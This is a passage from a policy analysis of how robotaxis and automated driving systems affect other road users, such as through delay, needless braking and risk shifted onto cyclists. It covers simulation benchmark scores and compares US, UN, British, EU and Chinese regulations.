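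Dong and colleagues calculate delay by comparing each vehicle's speed with the speed it could reach on an empty road. A vehicle travelling at half that speed for a minute loses 30 seconds. They include vehicles still queuing to enter the street, so a driver can't lower the measured delay by blocking the entrance to keep its own road clear. For safety, they count collisions and instances of braking harder than 3 m/s² for at least 0.3 seconds, and measure the share of following time with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. These figures cover the other vehicles as well as the ones under test, so they include sudden braking by following vehicles.

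To measure amplification, they use

peak speed-loss ratio = largest speed loss among the followers ÷ speed loss of the lead car

A speed-loss ratio above 1 means at least one follower lost more speed than the lead car did. Each of the eight measures gets a score, and a higher score is better. The score for throughput is the share of requested trips that vehicles completed. For each of the other seven, the score is 1 ÷ (1 + *x*/*c*), where *x* is the result and *c* is a fixed scale. For the speed-loss ratio *c* is 1, and for delay it is 60 seconds. The total is the average of the eight scores, multiplied by 100.

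| Driving software | Delay | Collisions | Hard braking | Peak speed loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (fixed rules) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 71.8 |
| CARLA Traffic Manager (fixed rules) | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 64.6 |
| LEAD (learned) | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 54.2 |
| UniAD (learned) | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 49.2 |
| Alpamayo (learned) | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 37.5 |

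The delay scores correspond to roughly 20 seconds a trip for the best software and 72 for the worst. The gap in peak speed loss is wider. A score of 0.52 corresponds to a ratio just under 1, and LEAD's 0.15 to a ratio of more than 5. LEAD does very well in tests that score only the vehicle itself, so its result here is good evidence that such tests can miss effects on traffic.

The comparison is weaker evidence that learned software drives inconsiderately. The two rule-based drivers received exact positions from the simulator, while the learned ones used sensor data, so some of the difference probably reflects poorer perception. The ratio also includes speed that followers lost for other reasons. The comparison has no human driver, and the published scores average the two levels of deployment, which hides the results for the level closer to today's streets, where automated vehicles are a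 minority.

Smoother driving could also offset additional crashes in the total score, because collisions make up one-eighth of it, the same as energy use. Yang and colleagues report each of their measures separately, which seems better for a regulator deciding on a permit.

### Whether delay is a harm

A vehicle that holds up a street takes time from everyone behind it without their consent. If a robotaxi hesitates for two minutes and delays 20 cars by an average of one minute each, it takes 20 minutes of other people's time to carry perhaps one passenger. Delay can also lead to danger, since drivers stuck behind a hesitant vehicle may overtake where they shouldn't. Delay is easy to measure, as both simulated tests show.

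The argument against counting delay is that everyone on a road delays everyone else. Buses stop, learners stall and cyclists climb hills slowly, and few people would call any of this harm. Safety also requires some delay. A robotaxi that waits for a man with a walking frame to finish crossing holds up the cars behind, so it would score worse on vehicle delay than one that squeezed past him. Ego2Flow's delay measure covers only vehicles, so it would not include the man's own wait at the kerb. It also gives a bus with forty passengers the same weight as an empty taxi.

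The measured delay also depends on the baseline. A driver who wants to do 35 mph but is stuck behind a robotaxi keeping to a 30 mph limit takes about 17 seconds longer to cover a mile. Those seconds count as a delay if the baseline is how people really drive, but not if it is lawful driving, because the driver was not entitled to exceed the limit.

Delay therefore seems worth counting, but only the part beyond what a careful, lawful driver would have caused, and separately from injuries. Adding the two requires deciding how many minutes of delay are as bad as a broken bone, which is a political choice that a test designer should not make by picking a scale. Blocked ambulances and fire engines need their own count, because a minute of their time can matter far more than a minute of a commuter's.

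### Checking each group separately

Overall safety can improve while some road users become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a district injure 80 people in cars and 20 cyclists a year, and after robotaxis replace them the figures are 50 and 30. Total injuries have fallen by a fifth, but injuries to cyclists have risen by half. A regulator who saw only the total would approve the fleet. Cyclists would have good reason to object, because they bear the added risk and may never ride in a robotaxi.

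A measure can also fail for one group of road users. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested six standard measures of danger on simulated accidents. Time to collision flagged only 3% of the pedestrians the researchers labelled as critical. Their labels are cautious and include people who could have walked into the vehicle's path but didn't, so this doesn't mean the measure missed 97% of collisions. But it assumes that road users keep moving in a straight line at a steady speed, which is reasonable for cars and much less so for pedestrians. A test that applied one threshold to everyone would probably undercount danger to pedestrians.

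A count of collisions doesn't show that the same impact can injure one road user more severely than another. Under the injury formula in *HABIT*, a pedestrian hit by a car at 5 metres per second has about a 15% chance of a serious injury, and one hit at 10 metres per second has about a 43% chance. People inside a car would usually fare much better at those speeds.

Checking every group separately can mislead a regulator because the number of injuries in each group quickly becomes small. If a regulator tests six groups for harm at the usual 5% level and the fleet has changed nothing, the chance that at least one group appears worse off is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, so a company could lose its permit by chance. More cyclists may also be hurt because the street has become pleasant enough for more people to cycle, so the regulator needs injury rates per mile cycled, which few cities have.

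A rule that no group may end up worse off could also block large benefits. In the district above, it would keep out a fleet that would injure 30 fewer people in cars but ten more cyclists. People would disagree about whether to accept that trade, and no measurement can settle it. The company might be able to avoid the trade by fixing whatever endangers the cyclists, but it will look for the fault only if somebody has counted cyclists' injuries separately.

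A workable compromise would be to publish each group's result with its margin of error and limit how much worse any group may do, instead of requiring proof that every group benefits. Simulation makes this easier, because the tester can keep running traffic until the cyclists' figures are as precise as the drivers'. VehicleArena is not yet suitable for this, because its single-car tasks have an average of 0.5 pedestrians each and its multi-car tasks have none.

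## What federal, British, European and UN rules cover

In the European Union, an automated vehicle that turns across traffic should not make a driver with priority brake harder than 3 metres per second squared (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, 2022). This limit shows that regulators can include effects on other road users in vehicle rules. The second disagreement among the four views is whether existing standards already cover such effects well enough. If they do, regulators only have to enforce them, but otherwise it matters who has the legal power to add requirements.

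### Federal vehicle standards

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers and write traffic law. The federal Safety Act defines motor vehicle safety as performance that "protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents". The public includes a driver behind the vehicle, so NHTSA can act on an induced crash even if that driver was following too closely.

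NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, without federal approval before sale. The standards mostly assume a human driver (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The brake standard, for example, covers whether a car can stop quickly enough, but not whether it brakes without a reason. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car can therefore meet every standard and still brake unnecessarily for objects such as plastic bags.

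NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes several proposed changes to the standards. Most would adapt rules on features such as gear displays and windscreen wipers to vehicles without manual controls, which removes obstacles for manufacturers but doesn't address how the vehicles affect drivers behind them. On 10 March 2026 the agency began work on a more important change, performance requirements for the driving system itself, which is still at an early stage.

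By law, those requirements and their test procedures must be practicable and "stated in objective terms". That would rule out a duty to be considerate, but probably not a test of needless braking. A tester could calculate, as in section 3, whether an assumed following car would hit the braking vehicle, and every tester would get the same answer for the same stop. Manufacturers would certainly challenge the assumptions about the following car.

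NHTSA has more freedom when a vehicle doesn't meet the existing standards, for instance because it has no steering wheel. The manufacturer then needs an exemption, which the agency can grant on whatever terms it considers appropriate. Since June 2025 it has been willing to revise those terms as a fleet grows. It could let a company start with a small fleet and require it to count the crashes that happen behind its vehicles before allowing more. This would cover only some fleets, because a company whose cars meet the standards needs no exemption.

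For now, NHTSA addresses effects on other road users mainly through investigations and recalls, as it did with Cruise's and Zoox's braking. The agency says its follow-up of crash reports led to seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, counting those for driver-assistance systems. Recalls can address effects that nobody thought to include in a standard, but only after the vehicles are on the road. They also require a safety risk, so a robotaxi that delays commuters without endangering anyone would be hard to recall.

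NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* also proposes a voluntary review programme. Applicants would need independent assessments of their safety processes. These assessments could produce useful evidence before a fleet expands, but a company that expected a bad one could choose not to apply.

### What federal law leaves to the states

Under the Safety Act's preemption clause, once a federal standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for the "same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. No federal standard yet covers how an ADS drives, so the clause doesn't seem to prevent California, for example, from requiring every robotaxi to pass a test for needless braking.

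That could change when NHTSA finishes its performance requirements. If the federal standard covered emergency braking, California would have to argue that braking without cause is a different aspect of performance, and a company would reply that both are braking. It isn't obvious who would win, and California could spend years developing a test it then had to drop.

California could also describe its test as a driving test, since states have always decided who is fit to drive. But an ADS is both the driver and part of the vehicle. A limit on how long it may hesitate at a junction looks like traffic law, a requirement for what its sensors must detect looks like a vehicle standard, and a braking test falls somewhere between the two.

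Federal law is most likely to preempt state rules on vehicle hardware. The law firm Covington thinks it may preempt two of California's current requirements, the voice device for emergency officials and the visual indicator that the ADS is engaged. Reporting rules seem safer because they don't require changes to the vehicle. California could probably require companies to report how close the following car was at each hard stop, which would fill the largest gap in its braking reports (section 2). This would still carry some legal risk, because federal law can override a state rule that obstructs a federal purpose, even if no federal standard covers the same subject.

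Congress could also settle the matter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 5 February, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and limit what states can do. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a state could not prohibit "in whole or in part" the manufacture or sale of vehicles whose maker has a compliant safety case. California might argue that its permits control where vehicles operate, not whether they can be sold. But a robotaxi company has little use for a vehicle it can't put on the road, so a court might see little difference between denying a permit and prohibiting a sale.

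A House subcommittee forwarded the bill by 12 votes to 11 (wtfvote.us, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against that version.

Proposed federal rules for driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles are part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion package that also funds roads, bridges and public transport. The House transport committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Members were voting on the whole package, so the margin doesn't show how many of them support its automated-vehicle rules. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that a manufacturer's safety case would have to support the conclusion that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Sidley considers the bill's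 preemption of state law narrow. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the United States joined China, Japan and European countries in voting for the first global rules on automated driving. The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles in two ways. UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can suit countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where a public authority approves each type of vehicle before sale.

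Neither text had taken full legal effect by December, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced the vote as approval of the rules. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It becomes law for the countries taking part unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. The American vote did not change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the global text, but can give notice that it is unable to.

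The UN text requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", which is a stricter baseline than the average driver in Waymo's comparison (section 4). A careful driver also considers the car behind, so the standard can implicitly cover needless braking.

The rules also deal with delay, which American law largely leaves out. Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation 185 concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed clearer guidance on what that means, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, a vehicle may join a main road from a ramp, slow for traffic lights or wait to make an unprotected turn, even if others have to adjust their speed.

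This exclusion is sensible, since any vehicle in traffic delays somebody, but it leaves the difficult cases open. Freezing in a roundabout for two minutes is surely an unreasonable disruption of traffic, unlike waiting for a gap at a busy turn. A robotaxi that waits eight seconds longer than most people would at every turn is harder to judge, because each wait looks normal but the drivers who follow it across town may lose several minutes.

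GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that, according to the co-chair of the drafting group, the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A measurement alone is therefore unlikely to settle whether a vehicle disrupts traffic unreasonably. The manufacturer argues that it does not, and the authority decides whether to accept that argument. Two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Guidance should reduce that risk, but it is not binding.

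The UN drafters can still add a measure of how automated vehicles affect other road users. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, an international body for motoring and motor sport, calls the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework". In November 2026 the main governments involved, including the United States and China, asked for authority to prepare amendments. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that also follows the UN work, gives target dates of January 2028 for the first drafts and January 2029 for the last. A UN test of forced braking or delay is therefore at least a couple of years away.

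### Great Britain

Britain plans to use the UN regulation to approve vehicles and then apply a test of its own. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a minister to authorise a vehicle that can travel "safely and legally" without a human driver. In judging safety, the minister must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft of this statement in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Comments closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

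The Act gives the principles two aims. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain must be safer than they would be without the vehicles. The second aim is broad enough to cover a cyclist swerving into a kerb, a crash behind a robotaxi that is not itself hit, and the extra traffic if people give up the train. In effect, its baseline is the same streets without the fleet (section 7), which is the hardest baseline to measure.

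Several of the ten draft principles concern people outside the vehicle. The vehicle should behave predictably, interact safely with other road users and emergency services, and take particular care around those most at risk. The sixth principle is to improve road safety for everyone, including by "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is the most direct treatment of risk shifting from one group to another in the wording quoted in this section.

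The draft does not define "disproportionate", so the word seems open to conflicting readings. In the district in section 7, robotaxis would mean 30 fewer injuries a year in cars but ten more among cyclists. The fleet's supporters could call that proportionate, while cyclists could object that a 50% rise in their injuries is disproportionate when everybody else's risk is falling.

Elsewhere in the consultation, the government takes the firmer position that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The fleet would fail that test. Ministers could put this in the principle itself if they mean it. If they mean to allow some trade-off between groups, they should say how much, so that companies know what limit to design for.

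The government decided against a numerical safety target. It argues that small British trials will not produce enough crashes for a firm conclusion, and that crash figures arrive too late to help with authorisation. The calculations in section 4 support both points. But both concern crash counts, and a tester can measure forced braking in a simulator before a vehicle carries anyone. The government accepts simulation as evidence in its consultation, so a numerical target for some effects on other road users looks feasible.

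Officials plan to assess driving behaviour instead. The agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the framework human examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. This could work quite well for hesitation, because British examiners already mark learners down for it. It would work less well for rare braking errors, which an examiner could easily miss in an hour's drive.

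The consultation also assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers and the roads will be safer. That is a reasonable starting point, but it can fail, as in the North Beach stoppage, when automated vehicles lost their phone signal and blocked a street together. Losing a phone signal would not make a group of careful human drivers do this.

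The draft is better on which human drivers to use for comparison. They should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the traffic rules, so beating the average driver would not be enough. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence suggested that a standard above careful and competent driving might lead to very cautious vehicles that provoke people into driving more aggressively around them. Ruling out this effect on other road users would require observing how people respond.

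After authorisation, the minister must monitor the whole fleet and report on it every year. The annual report would be a good place to publish separate injury figures for cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists. The Act requires an assessment of how well the fleet's performance matches the principles, and the sixth principle would be hard to assess without those figures.

### The European Union

Of these rules, the EU regulation has the most specific protection for other road users. It covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in automated parking. By default, traffic with priority should not have to slow down when an automated vehicle turns or crosses. If it does have to, the other driver is assumed to react in 1.5 seconds and can be expected to brake at no more than 3 m/s².

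With those figures, a driver doing 30 miles an hour covers about 20 metres before reacting and another 30 metres while braking to a stop. A robotaxi that wants to turn across the road must leave a gap of about 50 metres, or 3.7 seconds. If it turns when the other car is 35 metres away, the driver has only 15 metres left after reacting and must brake at about 6 m/s². The robotaxi has then broken the limit even if there is no collision.

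This rule uses the "braking needed" measure from section 7, which partly answers the doubt about whether anyone can measure effects that stop short of a crash. More specific traffic rules take precedence over it, its figures assume a good, dry road, and a manufacturer can use different figures if it documents why they leave no unreasonable risk.

The limit also protects only traffic that the vehicle turns into or across, so the driver behind has no equivalent protection if the vehicle brakes for a plastic bag in its own lane. A regulator could extend the same figures to that driver. In the section 7 example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second with 20 metres between them. To keep the follower's braking at 3 m/s² or less, the vehicle ahead could brake at no more than about 2.6 m/s². With a 40-metre gap, it could brake at up to about 3.5 m/s².

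A fair objection to this extension is that traffic with priority is entitled to keep going, whereas a driver who follows too closely is usually breaking the rules. Companies would resist a limit that became tighter the worse the other person drove. A regulator could meet the objection by assuming a lawful gap and applying the limit only when the vehicle had no need to brake harder. That would protect careful followers but leave out many of the people most likely to crash.

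Other parts of the regulation cover needless braking in general terms. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk to occupants "and other road users", including from a "false/missed detection". Mistaking a plastic bag for a solid object is a false detection. The vehicle must also drive with "stable, low-dynamic, longitudinal behaviour", meaning without speeding up or slowing down sharply.

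The regulation lacks a test that would catch the problem. The minimum set of scenarios includes a braking car ahead, vehicles cutting in, and pedestrians and cyclists crossing, mostly to see whether the vehicle avoids hitting them. In the regulation's table of example events, the other road users are in front or to the side, and none comes from behind. The scenarios forbid unnecessary slowing only before a vehicle moves into a motorway exit lane.

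Some limits on braking that were written for other reasons may also help the driver behind. A vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers must normally keep its combined acceleration, including braking, to 2.4 m/s². A vehicle making a controlled stop because it cannot continue should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The rules give no comparable figure for everyday braking by an ordinary robotaxi with belted passengers.

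The regulation also covers delay, requiring the vehicle to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by "avoiding disruption to the flow of traffic". It doesn't specify how many seconds of delay or how many delayed vehicles count as disruption. The approval authority may test any of the performance requirements, including this one, but it would first have to work out how to test it.

Under the European rule, when a crash can't be avoided, protecting people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside". California's exception for breaking traffic law (section 2) has no such condition, and a benefit to the occupants alone can be enough. The European rule would stop a developer from programming a vehicle to save its passenger by sacrificing a cyclist. It is less useful for the small, routine choices about gaps and speeds that account for most of the risk.

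The definition of unreasonable risk matters more for those choices. A risk is unreasonable if its "overall level" for occupants and other road users together is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Total injuries fall in the district with the cyclists, so the fleet would appear to pose no unreasonable risk under this definition.

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. It also suggested that vehicles might have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. The advice isn't binding, and the regulation's definition of risk doesn't go as far. Under a strict version of the recommendation, chance alone would often make one group look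 worse off, a problem described in section 7.

The regulation also suggests a numerical target of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is one per 200 million miles, well below the American rate in section 4. The manufacturer may use a different measure. A rate per hour includes time when a vehicle is stuck, so an hour that a robotaxi spends blocking a fire station exit counts as an hour without a death.

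Once vehicles are in service, the manufacturer has to report on their safety. Each vehicle records 17 kinds of event, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and controlled stops, with the time, place and reason. These required records, like California's braking reports, contain nothing about any road user behind the vehicle.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026. According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*, the change prepares the way for mass-market parking systems. It therefore concerns places where vehicles move slowly and seldom have traffic close behind.

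### China

China issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. IGARR's *China* (2026) describes the assessment as a combination of a safety case review and conformity tests. China's representative told a UN meeting that the national rules build on the draft UN regulation and add more detailed provisions.

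A second test may matter more for other road users. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes a draft traffic law that would require a qualified institution to test whether an automated vehicle obeys traffic rules before its maker could get production approval. Officials published a draft of the test methods in September. California has no test by an outside institution before approval, though a vehicle can obey every traffic rule and still brake for no reason.

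Shanghai has gone further on obstruction. Since 30 October 2026, it has required companies to send staff within 15 minutes to any driverless test or demonstration vehicle that becomes immobilized. California's SB 1246 will require companies to send somebody immediately, starting in July 2028.

### How the regimes compare

The table leaves out China, whose new standard is not yet in force. For Britain it uses the June 2026 draft.

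| Regime | Does it name an effect on others? | Does it measure one? | Who checks? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Only through a general duty to protect the public | Reported crashes, but no driving test | The manufacturer certifies; NHTSA investigates | Mostly after sale |
| UN rules | Yes, including unreasonable disruption to traffic | Mostly through the safety case and monitoring, with few strict pass marks | The manufacturer, and an authority where approval is required | Before and after |
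| Great Britain | Yes, including disproportionate risk to any group | No numerical target; officials assess behaviour | The minister, with help from government agencies | Before, then yearly |
| European Union | Yes, including disruption and people outside the vehicle | Partly, through the limit on forced braking | The manufacturer, with checks and tests by the approval authority | Before, with reports afterwards |

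The legal wording largely supports the claim that existing standards already cover effects on other road users. A regulator could probably act on any effect in section 1, except ordinary delay in the United States. The claim is weaker for testing, because none of the four regimes sets a numerical limit on how often a vehicle may brake without cause or how long it may hold up a bus.

Some authorities have more power than others to supply those figures. The European Commission can amend its regulation, while member states still control local transport services and where the vehicles operate. A British minister can revise the principles, but the government is reluctant to require more than the UN text does because extra requirements could delay deployment. In the United States, NHTSA could write a national test, which might leave California with less freedom to experiment than it has now.
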